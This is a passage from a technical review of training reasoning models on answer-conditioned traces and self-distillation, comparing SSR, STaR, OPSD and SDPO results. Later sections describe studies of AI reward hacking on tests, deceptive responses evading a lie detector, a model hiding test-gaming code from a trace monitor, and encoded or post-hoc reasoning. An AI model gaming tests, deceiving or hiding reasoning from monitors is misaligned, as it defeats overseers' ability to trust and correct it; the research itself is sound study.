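I(y; S | x) ≤ 3n + Σ ε_i

Here I is mutual information, measured in bits, and ε_i is the most information that the description in step i reveals. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits, so the tags of a 12-step skeleton carry at most 36. That is little compared with the information in a long response, but more than enough to encode an answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and needs about 10 bits. The limit does not apply to the finished trace, because the response is still in the model's context when it writes the paragraphs.

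SSR lowered all three scores, but it removed only about 30% of the excess in trajectory anchoring over forward traces and 22% of the excess in probabilistic anchoring. Peng and colleagues also replaced the visible response with a different one and had the model write the trace again. The score for how much the content words changed was 0.903 for neutral traces and 0.856 for SSR traces, so most of the dependence on the response seems to remain. A judge found that 98.9% of SSR traces still aimed at the same request, stance and kind of output as the response, compared with 99.6% of neutral traces, so the SSR traces hadn't simply become vaguer or gone off the subject.

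The SSR prompt is also much longer than the neutral one and includes instructions to write a derivation and avoid restating the response, so the skeleton may account for only part of the improvement.

### The distilled version

Models that are merely prompted to use SSR sometimes omit tags or put results in the skeleton. SSR-D, the distilled version, therefore trains a teacher in the format:

1. Qwen3-Max writes traces for a set of questions and responses.
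2. Qwen3-235B divides each trace into steps, tags them and turns them into a skeleton.
3. Peng and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3-235B on these examples.
4. The resulting teacher writes 100,000 new skeletons and traces, which serve as training data for the students.

The student's loss has two terms:

L = − log p(S | x, y) − log p(z | x, y, S)

Both terms are conditioned on y so, as written, the student receives the response as input while it learns to produce the skeleton and the trace. In STaR, the student receives only the question as input. SSR-D's traces may depend less on the response, but its student still trains with an input it won't have when it is used. None of the ablations removes the response from the student's input, so they don't show how much this matters.

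### What the students gained and lost

Peng and colleagues used 100,000 LMArena requests for the main comparison. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. In ArenaHard, a language model judges responses to difficult user requests. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps to instructions and remembers details over a long conversation. GPQA-Diamond is the graduate-level science test, and AIME 2025 has 30 competition problems.

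| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Suppression with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Among the trained models, SSR-D did best in every column. It also led on ArenaHard and MultiChallenge for the three other students, including Qwen3-32B, where it raised the ArenaHard score from 68.2 to 72.0. There are no scores for the untrained models on these two tests, so we can't tell whether any of this training was better than none.

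Part of SSR-D's advantage may come from its teacher, which learned from Qwen3-Max's traces as well as from the format, but the ablations suggest that the format contributes. Qwen3-8B scored 52.2 on ArenaHard when the skeleton and the reasoning were interleaved, 53.4 without the descriptions and 55.8 without the tags.

The results for suppression fit the theory less well. If greater process dependence made traces worse for training, suppression should have lowered the students' scores. It did on MultiChallenge, where the version with a threat reduced Qwen3-8B's score by 5.2 points, or about 14 of 273 conversations. But both versions slightly improved the same model's scores on ArenaHard and on tests of emotional intelligence and instruction-following.

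### The hint or the missing mathematics

After neutral training, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0 to 33.3, or from 21 problems to 10. Peng and colleagues take this as the clearest sign that answer-conditioned traces teach a harmful shortcut. They also concede that the training data contained no mathematics comparable to competition problems. Fine-tuning on 100,000 general chat requests might have weakened the model's mathematical ability whoever wrote the traces.

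Trace length could matter too. In the analysis with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, neutral and skeleton-guided traces averaged under 400 tokens, whereas the DeepSeek-R1 traces used to test Trace Inversion averaged over 6,000. A student trained on short traces may learn to stop before solving a hard problem.

Only part of the fall can be attributed to how the traces were written. SSR-D used the same kind of requests and recovered 10.9 of the 36.7 points, though its teacher may have contributed to the recovery. The other 25.8 points could be due to the response's remaining influence, the subject matter or the length. For Qwen3-32B, neutral training lowered the score from 73.3 to 56.7. The score was also 56.7 with SSR, and it was 59.2 with SSR-D.

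Separating these causes would require training the same student on forward traces for the same requests and testing it on AIME. Peng and colleagues compared forward and answer-conditioned traces on a smaller set of 16,000 requests, but they report only ArenaHard scores.

| Training traces | Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher | Kimi2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| One forward trace | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three forward traces | 46.7 | 39.2 |
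| Neutral, answer-conditioned | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Suppression | 45.5 | 36.9 |
| SSR | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| SSR-D | 55.1 | 44.0 |

With both teachers, even a single forward trace was better than a neutral answer-conditioned one, although the teacher could draw on a refined response when writing the answer-conditioned trace. When the teacher made three attempts and chose the best, SSR beat that choice by 1.5 points with one teacher and only 0.4 with the other. A developer may therefore gain little by showing answers to a teacher that can already handle the questions, unless the traces follow something like SSR-D.

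### The same problems with and without a hint

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in mathematics by having Qwen3-8B write traces for the same 935 problems under two prompts. One prompt showed only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct final answers, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set in the same way.

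| Test | Forward traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.6 | 40.2 |

These are averages over three training runs. The untrained model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training on its own forward traces did no harm, and the hint accounts for almost all of the 16-point loss. Training on forward traces shortened to the length of the hinted ones still gave 95.0, which rules out length as the cause. The hint can therefore seriously reduce math performance even when the training data contains a lot of mathematics.

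Hints did no measurable harm on GPQA-Diamond, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its multiple-choice questions needing little derivation. But before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 in their tests and 58.1 in Peng and colleagues' tests, so the two evaluations must have differed. The drop to 49.5 that Peng and colleagues saw may have come more from their training data than from the hint.

Much of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47% of the hinted traces and 27% of the forward ones. A student trained only on the hinted traces with early answers scored 64.2 on MATH-500, while one trained on the other hinted traces scored 86.2. Students trained on forward traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8, so the difference was not due to the problems.

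Lee and colleagues then deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each early-answer trace. This removed a median of 1.4% of the text and raised the student's score from 64.2 to 88.8. A simple check for early answers would therefore catch much of the damage that a correctness filter misses.

The loss ranged from 1.2 points for a DeepSeek-distilled Llama model to 29.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Across eight models trained on their own traces, the loss had a correlation of 0.96 with how much more often a model stated the answer early when it was given the answer. Developers could measure this increase on a small sample before training.

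The model could also solve all 935 problems without help, so the hints were unnecessary. STaR adds hinted traces only for problems the model has failed. Lee and colleagues imitated that procedure too, and the extra traces lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model that started at 79.6 reached 92.2 with forward traces alone and 90.7 with hinted traces added. Hints raised GPT-J's score on CommonsenseQA in the original STaR experiments, but GPT-J is a far weaker model and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test.

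### Changing what the model does with the answer

Lee and colleagues also kept the answer visible and changed the instruction. When they asked the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the student's score rose from 78.9 to 90.7. With two neutral instructions, the student scored 93.7 and 94.3. Seeing the answer seems to lower the score by about a point, and the request to reach it accounts for the rest of the drop.

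This appears to conflict with the findings of Peng and colleagues, whose suppression prompts also tell the model not to give the answer away. But the derive-first instruction also tells the model what to do instead, and the material is different. In a mathematics trace, one early line can give away the result, so postponing it removes much of the problem. A chat response has no such line, and a model can follow the response's structure throughout the trace without quoting it.

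Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, build on both studies. Their teacher first gives its own answer with brief steps. It then derives each step from the problem in a separate call, treating the first answer as possibly wrong. In their example, √((x − 1)²) = 2, a teacher asked to explain the answer x = 3 may correctly check it by substitution, while an independent derivation should also find x = −1. Across two teachers, two students and four benchmarks, the method had the best score in 14 of 16 comparisons with three published baselines. The method changes the number of calls as well as the wording, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of treating the answer as possibly wrong.

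Another option is to show the model less of the answer or solution. *HEAL* (2026) gives the teacher a hint only where its uncertainty jumps. It then discards traces with abrupt transitions, which may mean the teacher forced the reasoning to fit the answer. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) shows the first 80% of a human-written solution. On 4,428 competition problems, the guided attempts solved 5.85% that ordinary sampling never solved but missed 3.61% that ordinary sampling did solve, for a net gain of 2.2 points. Training can use correct solutions from both.

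### Where answer-conditioned traces did better

Two results from October 2026 favour answer-conditioned traces. In both, the traces came from a model trained on real forward traces to write them, as in Trace Inversion, instead of from a model prompted to do so.

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator on traces from the Qwen family and used it to write new reasoning for 5,000 answers from Claude Fable 5. A Qwen student trained on these traces scored 68.3 on HumanEval+ and 59.5 on MBPP+, two tests of writing short programs. Trained instead on Fable 5's own reasoning for the same answers, the student scored 64.6 and 52.4. Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from its own family's style.

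This is weak evidence. Each result comes from one training run, and the HumanEval+ difference amounts to six problems. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning scored 66.5 partway through training, 33.5 later, and 64.6 at the end, so changing the stopping point can shift the score by more than the reported advantage. The paper also promotes a data service that provides such traces. Even if the result holds, it compares traces in a style familiar to the student with traces in another model's style, and the benefit of the familiar style could outweigh the harm of having seen the answer.

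*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) offers a better-controlled case. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO until it stopped improving, then trained a copy to reconstruct the model's successful traces from the question and the answer. At first the copy tended to ignore the answer. Korman corrected this by adding a loss term that requires the copy to give traces leading to correct answers a higher probability than traces leading to wrong ones.

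A filter then kept a reconstructed trace only if the original model, given the question and that trace, produced the correct answer. On problems that the original model had solved at most a quarter of the time, training on the filtered traces raised its success rate per attempt from 8% to 19%, which was also better than training on the model's own successful forward traces. More GRPO training reached 23% but required new attempts throughout.

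Korman acknowledges that the filter can't tell whether a trace merely copies the answer. Countdown also suits the method unusually well, because its answer is the full expression, which already contains most of the solution. The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where the answer is a single number. On GSM8K's hard problems, one reconstructed trace led the original model to the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 7% for its own attempts. The corresponding figures on Countdown were 45% and 9%.

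## What a model learns from traces written with help that is then removed

An answer-conditioned trace can be correct in every line and still misrepresent where its answer came from. A trace is valid if every step follows from the question and the steps before it, useful if a student model performs better after training on it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A trace can have some of these properties and lack others.

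Suppose the prompt says that the answer to 3 × 4 − 2 is 10, and a model writes "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10". Both steps are valid, and a student could learn arithmetic from them. But if the model would have answered 11 when the prompt said 11, the steps did not produce the answer, and the trace is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trace that is neither valid nor faithful. Given a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4", a model obtained a cosine of 0.8, noted that 4/5 is also 0.8, and concluded that the result was 4. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and correct them without saying so, so a right answer can follow a trace that doesn't lead to it.

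Whether a trace's reasoning is valid can determine whether training on it helps, particularly when the answer is easy to guess. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) applied STaR to logic problems with few possible answers. Training on every trace that reached the correct answer gave no meaningful improvement, but training only on traces with formally certified reasoning raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

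A student model's reasoning trace may be faithful even if the traces it was trained on were not. A teacher that copies its answer from the prompt writes an unfaithful trace, because the answer didn't come from the reasoning. The student never sees that prompt, so it can't copy the answer and may reach it through the reasoning it writes.

### Guessing first and justifying afterwards

A short derivation suggests what the student will do instead. Let q(z | x, y) be the probability that the teacher writes trace z for question x when shown answer y. Let s(y | x) be the probability that the student can assign to each possible answer before it writes anything. If those probabilities are well calibrated and the student can work out nothing more in advance, the lowest training loss comes from

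p(z | x) = Σ_y s(y | x) · q(z | x, y)

Sampling from this mixture amounts to guessing an answer and then writing the justification the teacher would have given for it. If the student guesses right 30% of the time, the other 70% of its traces will justify wrong answers just as fluently. In the earlier number puzzle, the teacher's trace opened with "let us test 41". The student can learn to open with "let us test 37", but the teacher's traces contain no example of what to do when the test fails.

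Real students fall somewhere between this extreme and proper derivation, because answer-conditioned traces also contain real calculations to learn from. Still, the derivation implies that students will commit to an answer early, and Lee and colleagues found this in their students' solutions to MATH-500 problems, written with no answer in the prompt. The student trained on hinted traces stated its final answer early more often than the student trained on forward traces, which behaved like the untrained model. The gap was 9.4 points even on the 387 problems that every model in the comparison solved, so it wasn't just a result of getting more problems wrong.

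An answer that appears early in a trace doesn't prove that the later steps had no effect. Changing the hint is a more direct test. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a teacher's prompt with a random wrong one. The teacher's solution ended on that wrong answer four to five times as often as the solution of a teacher given no answer, which could reach it only by making the same mistake independently. RAVR's geothermal example lacked this kind of test, although the result here comes from a different model and different questions.

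*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Teacher models explained why an image was or wasn't persuasive, with and without the correct label, and the two sets of explanations scored about 92% on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning. But the comparison included only cases that the teacher had judged correctly without the label, where the label has least to add. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same image would probably score high whether the verdict or the reasons came first.

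### Measuring the student instead of the teacher

An early attempt to measure the students' faithfulness gave a surprisingly favourable result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, showed a 20-billion-parameter teacher the correct answers to commonsense and fact-checking questions. They then trained 3-billion-parameter students to write the teacher's traces and answers from the questions alone. To score faithfulness, they had a separate model predict each student's answer, right or wrong:

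LAS = accuracy given the question and the trace − accuracy given the question alone

The students scored higher than the teacher did when it reasoned without the answer, often by a wide margin. They scored higher still when the teacher favoured words that the correct answer made more likely than a wrong answer did. Favouring these words deliberately increases the answer's influence on the trace, which is the opposite of what Peng and colleagues recommend.

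The conflict comes largely from what LAS measures. LAS is high whenever the trace reveals the student's answer, and a trace that states a guess and then defends it reveals the answer completely. LAS therefore measures whether the trace and the answer agree, which is useful but doesn't show that the trace led to the answer.

Wang and colleagues also trained for that stronger property, using a loss mask. They gave the teacher a wrong answer y′ and had it write a trace z′ in support. The student then read this trace and learned to give the wrong answer:

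L = − Σ log p(y′_t | x, z′, y′_1 … y′_(t−1))

The loss covers only the answer's tokens, so the student learns to follow a bad trace without learning to write one. A keyword separates these examples from the ordinary ones. Because the same question now appears with different answers, the student can't rely on the question alone. This training raised LAS further and left accuracy about the same.

A more recent experiment tests whether a model's answer depends on the facts of the case. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the statute, charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases. The teacher received each case and its judgment. In early trials, it wrote explanations that started from the verdict, so the team told it to work forward in four steps, from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence. They then compared models trained on each kind of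 trace. To test counterfactual consistency, lawyers changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the amount of a drug, and checked whether the model's output changed in the direction the law requires.

| Teacher's instruction | Sentence score after SFT | Sentence score after reinforcement learning | Counterfactual consistency after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, answer first | 0.404 | 0.522 | 0.60 |
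| Forward, in four steps | 0.422 | 0.551 | 0.83 |

The sentence scores differ little, but consistency differs by 23 points. The untrained model scored 0.43 on consistency, and the student trained on forward-ordered traces scored 0.61 after SFT, halfway through the process. The student trained on answer-first traces had reached only about that level by the end. A developer who checked only the predictions would have missed most of the difference.

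Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned traces drive the predictions. That goes a little too far, because a model could respond to the changed fact directly and write a trace to match. Reinforcement learning also rewarded agreement between the four steps. Both teachers had seen the judgment, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing order. That order seems to cause much of the harm usually attributed to seeing the answer, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments with different instructions.

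### A model built to rationalize

Measures of faithfulness are hard to validate because nobody knows which traces are faithful. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues therefore built models with known faults, called model organisms, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples from each of three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a binary string alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. They chose tasks that seem to require written reasoning. A different model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of the problems without a reasoning trace and more than 92% with one.

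A control model was trained on the questions, verified traces and answers. The post-hoc model was trained on the same data, except that each question also stated the correct answer. Two other models learned different faults. One wrote its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key terms, and the other wrote about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer.

The three measures compare p, the probability of the model's answer after its own trace, with its probability after a change to the trace:

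Necessity = (log p − log p_none) / −(log p + log p_none)

Paraphrasability = (log p_para − log p) / −(log p_para + log p)

Substantivity = (log p − log p_other) / −(log p + log p_other)

p_none is the probability with no trace, p_para is the probability after another model has reworded the trace, and p_other is the probability after a trace of equal length from an unrelated task. A healthy trace should have high Necessity and Substantivity, because the answer depends on it, and Paraphrasability near zero, because only its meaning matters. A post-hoc trace should have Necessity near zero.

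If removing the trace lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 18%, Necessity is 0.88. But a fall from 99.9% to 99% still gives 0.82, because the formula compares logarithms, which are tiny when the model is almost certain. A trace can therefore score high while making almost no practical difference. Liu and colleagues track how far the whole distribution of scores shifts from its starting point, measured in standard deviations, rather than relying on single scores.

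Liu and colleagues took measurements at four points during one pass through the data. On all three tasks, the post-hoc model's Necessity fell further and further below its starting level, compared with the control. Paraphrasability identified the coded traces, though on the grid task its signal was clearest early and then faded. Substantivity identified the unrelated traces. Liu and colleagues recommend checking throughout training because the signals appeared at different times.

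In this experiment, the prompt contained the answer during both training and testing, even when Necessity was measured without a trace, so the post-hoc model could copy it. STaR instead trains on traces generated with the answer given, but removes the answer from the training prompt. The fall in Necessity validates the measure, but it doesn't show whether models trained with STaR rely less on their reasoning when the answer isn't in the prompt.

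No published experiment appears to have settled that question. It would require training one student on hinted traces and another on forward traces for the same problems, then testing both without hints on a measure such as Necessity. The usual test of faithfulness puts a misleading hint in the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it, so it can't be used on students tested without hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models followed such a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither.

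A related concern is monitorability, or how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied three other kinds of training that can reduce it: training for shorter traces, against a monitor, and on synthetic documents. To repair the damage, they rewarded traces that made the model's own output more predictable than its other traces for the same prompt did. One model had learned to hide code that passed only the visible tests. A monitor reading its traces caught 1.4% of these cases before the repair and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

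This method might not help a student model that guesses an answer and then justifies it. Such a model's traces already state the guess, so an observer could predict its answer without learning why it chose that answer.

### Honest solutions that teach cheating

The removed help can also be an instruction. When the same instruction applies to every question, the student can learn to write as if it were always present, which is called context distillation. An instruction like this is easier to absorb than answers, which differ for every question and so can't be learned in advance.

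It can happen even when a filter removes every output that follows the instruction. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, used short programming problems that came with test cases, one of them wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing special code for that input, which they counted as reward hacking, or gaming the tests. The experiment had three steps:

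1. Tell GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests, even by special-casing the wrong one, and sample ten solutions to each problem.
2. Discard the solutions that game the tests, using a language model as judge and then checking by hand.
3. Train GPT-4o-mini on the remaining traces and solutions, with the instruction removed.

With the instruction, the model had gamed the tests 28% of the time. The final training set had only 146 examples, all honest solutions. Yet after training on them without the instruction, the model gamed new problems of the same kind significantly more often than before. When the instruction stayed in the training prompt, the same examples made gaming less frequent.

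The traces may explain this result. Half of them mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. One discusses using "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", but the program that follows is correct. Another says the code will return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the code correctly returns the largest. The filter checks only the code, so it accepts a trace that describes a plan to cheat even when the program doesn't follow that plan. Most traces are less striking, and seven of ten chosen at random looked innocent.

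A second explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text doesn't express it. This works mainly between copies of the same model, so the team also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Gaming increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed the tests before this training. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more gaming than keeping it. So the visible content of the traces must account for part of the effect, although subliminal learning may add to it in GPT-4o-mini.

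One reader pointed out in the comments that the team had described the training and test problems as identically distributed but had filtered gaming out of the training outputs only. Another suspected that the filter favoured problems on which gaming is unnatural. On such problems, talking about the tests may be the closest a model comes to gaming them, and training would reinforce it. Choosing among ten solutions reduces this bias, because problems on which gaming is natural can still supply an honest example. The team predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

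*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* also reports that honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on examples that all gamed the tests. The comparison is weakened because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so a model could learn to limit its gaming to prompts that contain the instruction. More importantly, no model was trained on the programs without their traces. If gaming still increased without them, the planning in the traces couldn't be the cause. The effect has appeared only in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

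For answer-conditioned traces, the experiment is a warning about outcome filters such as STaR's.

### Reversing the two prompts

The same mechanism can also help the developer. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) reversed the contrast between the prompts. The model writes its outputs under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, such as "be honest to the user", and is then trained on those outputs with a prompt that is neutral about the misbehaviour or even requests it. The method leaves the scoring unchanged, so it is meant for cases where the reward is known to be flawed but is hard to fix.

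In one test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each request and was trained on the one that scored best on an easily gamed measure, such as the number of keywords. When the same prompt was used for writing and training, the model gamed the measure more after training, even if the prompt forbade it. When the writing prompt was more restrictive about gaming than the training prompt, the model gamed the measure less than before training. Adding unrelated instructions did not have this effect. A training prompt with a general request to overfit the evaluation worked better than one that named the specific trick.

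Another test trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using a reward model that favoured lies a detector had missed. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. When it caught 95%, ordinary training did slightly better, with 4.4% of responses deceptive compared with 6.0% for recontextualization. Azarbal and colleagues later found that part of the benefit in this setting came from an interaction with GRPO's limit on the size of updates.

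The method makes the model worse at following instructions, because training repeatedly pairs instructions with outputs that disobey them. In a test on sycophancy, ordinary training lowered a score for following precise instructions from 60.1 to 57.6, and the recontextualized versions lowered it to about 55.5. General response quality was much the same. Azarbal and colleagues also warn that the method's benefit may shrink over longer training.

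### Safety rules as removed context

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2024, is the best-known method that intentionally removes context after the traces are written. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the procedure. Each training prompt is labeled with a safety category, and each category has a written policy. A model receives the prompt with the relevant policy and writes a trace that applies the policy, followed by a response. The developers then discard the policy and fine-tune a student on the prompt, trace and response. Reinforcement learning with a reward model often follows.

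This resembles STaR's hint, except that thousands of traces apply the same few policies, so the student can memorise the missing rules and recall them when a request calls for them. When the student then cites a rule in its trace, the citation may be faithful, meaning that the remembered rule affects the response. The student may also be citing the rule out of habit while giving a refusal it would have given anyway, and we can't tell which from a convincing trace alone. A test would have to change or remove the remembered rule and check whether the response changes.

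*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most later safety training for reasoning models also aims to make a model respond as it would under a safety prompt, without needing the prompt. Case-augmented deliberative alignment, a successor from July 2026 that *SIGMA* (2026) cites, adds precedents to the rules. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticises these methods for giving the rules and the analysis that follows them equal importance in SFT, which a loss mask could change.

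There is some evidence that the training affects behaviour as well as wording. Azarbal and colleagues note that deliberative alignment substantially reduced covert behaviour in earlier work, though the reduction was not considered sufficient for future models.

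## Letting a teacher that knows the answer grade the student's own reasoning

When a model that knows the answer writes the traces, the student trains on text it would rarely have produced itself. Careful prompting reduces this train-inference mismatch but does not remove it. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which appeared in January 2026, uses the informed model to grade traces instead of writing them. The student writes a trace from the question alone. A copy of the same model, with the worked solution in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at every position in that trace. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

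### One position in the loss

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the method for mathematics. Their teacher's prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way, but the teacher never writes anything. One pass through the student's trace is enough to compute the loss:

L = (1/|ŷ|) · Σ_n Σ_v min( p_T(v) · log[ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ], τ )

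Here ŷ is the student's trace and |ŷ| is its length in tokens. At each position n, p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v after the tokens the student has already written. Without the cap τ, the inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The teacher keeps the model's starting weights while the student is trained.

Zhao and colleagues added the cap because the two copies disagreed much more about connecting words than about numbers and operators, so style would have dominated the training. The cap also has a less obvious effect, which this invented example shows for one position with three possible next tokens and τ = 0.05. The last two columns show how far a training step pushes each token's score up or down.

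| Next token | Student | Teacher | Term | Capped term | Push without cap | Push with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.236 | 0.050 | +0.200 | −0.025 |
| wait | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.090 | −0.090 | −0.250 | +0.035 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.050 | +0.050 | −0.010 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.202** | **0.010** | **0** | **0** |

Without the cap, training pushes each token by the teacher's probability minus the student's, which makes "wait" less likely. With the cap, the terms for "so" and "12" are constant, and only the term for "wait" affects the gradient. Because that term shrinks as "wait" becomes more likely, training moves the student away from the teacher. If the capped tokens held only a small part of the teacher's probability, the student would still move roughly in the right direction.

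In STaR and RAVR, the model that knows the answer writes the reasoning traces. In OPSD, the student writes its own reasoning, and the teacher that knows the answer provides a target at every position, whether or not the student's answer is right. This trains the student to continue from its own prefixes, including those with mistakes. Each target is a probability distribution over the next token, so it can give weight to the first token of both "3 × 4" and "4 × 3".

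The hint can still leak. If the student has written "let us test" in the earlier number puzzle, the informed copy will put most of its probability on 41 coming next, a number the student can again only guess.

### The first results and their cost

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, which have an optional thinking mode in which the model writes a long trace in a separate block before answering. With thinking off, the model responds directly, though it may still show some working. They turned thinking off for the student and on for the teacher during training, and turned it on for the tests. The averages below cover AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another student competition, with 12 attempts at each problem.

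| Training | AIME 2025, 1.7B | Average, 1.7B | Average, 4B | Average, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 36.3 | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 38.3 | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, step 100 | 41.1 | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.9 | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

The often-quoted rise from 36.7 to 43.9 uses the best of several checkpoints, chosen by test score. By step 100 the score had fallen to 41.1. The GRPO figures are also the best from each run, so the comparison is fair. OPSD leads by 5.7 points for the smallest model and by less than one point for the others. Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

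For each problem, OPSD generated one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens, whereas GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000. But *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of OPSD, cites a timing on Qwen3-8B in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step 11.2, with the budget held equal. OPSD has to run the trace through both copies of the model, so the time it saves comes from needing fewer steps.

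### Error messages instead of solutions

OPSD needs a worked solution for every problem. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoided this with SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt:

1. The student writes several programs for the same problem.
2. The environment runs each program and returns text, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it.
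3. A copy of the model sees the problem with this feedback, a successful program from the same batch if there is one, or both. It then scores the original attempt token by token.
4. Training moves the student towards the copy's probabilities.

In a small demonstration, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and then received the feedback "Don't include n." The informed copy's predictions differed from the program at only a few tokens, where the range needed changing.

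On 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also had the informed teacher write programs and fine-tuned a student on the successful ones. That student reached 42.7%, and the method needs twice as much generated text. Its teacher stayed at its starting weights, while SDPO's teacher normally improves during training, but SDPO with a frozen teacher also peaked at 48.8%. With the same model and similar hints, having the teacher grade the student's attempts therefore scored about 6 points higher than training the student on programs the teacher wrote.

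Hübotter and colleagues normally use a running average of the student's past weights as the teacher, so the teacher changes more slowly than the student. When they instead copied the student's weights into the teacher after every update, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. SDPO also depends on a model that can use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors. The model scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% when the teacher saw only the prompt. The prompt-only version scored higher in all three runs, but the scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%.

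### Fewer doubts and fewer ways to a solution

A model can become more accurate on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Robert and Qader call this "collapse", meaning that the set of reasoning paths the model can produce narrows. In one experiment they review, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Measuring the randomness of the model's individual tokens did not reveal the loss, so a developer has to measure pass@k.

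Models that reason at length can lose average accuracy too. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues tested five thinking models and found relative losses of up to 17%. The usual explanation starts from the gap between the two copies at a single token:

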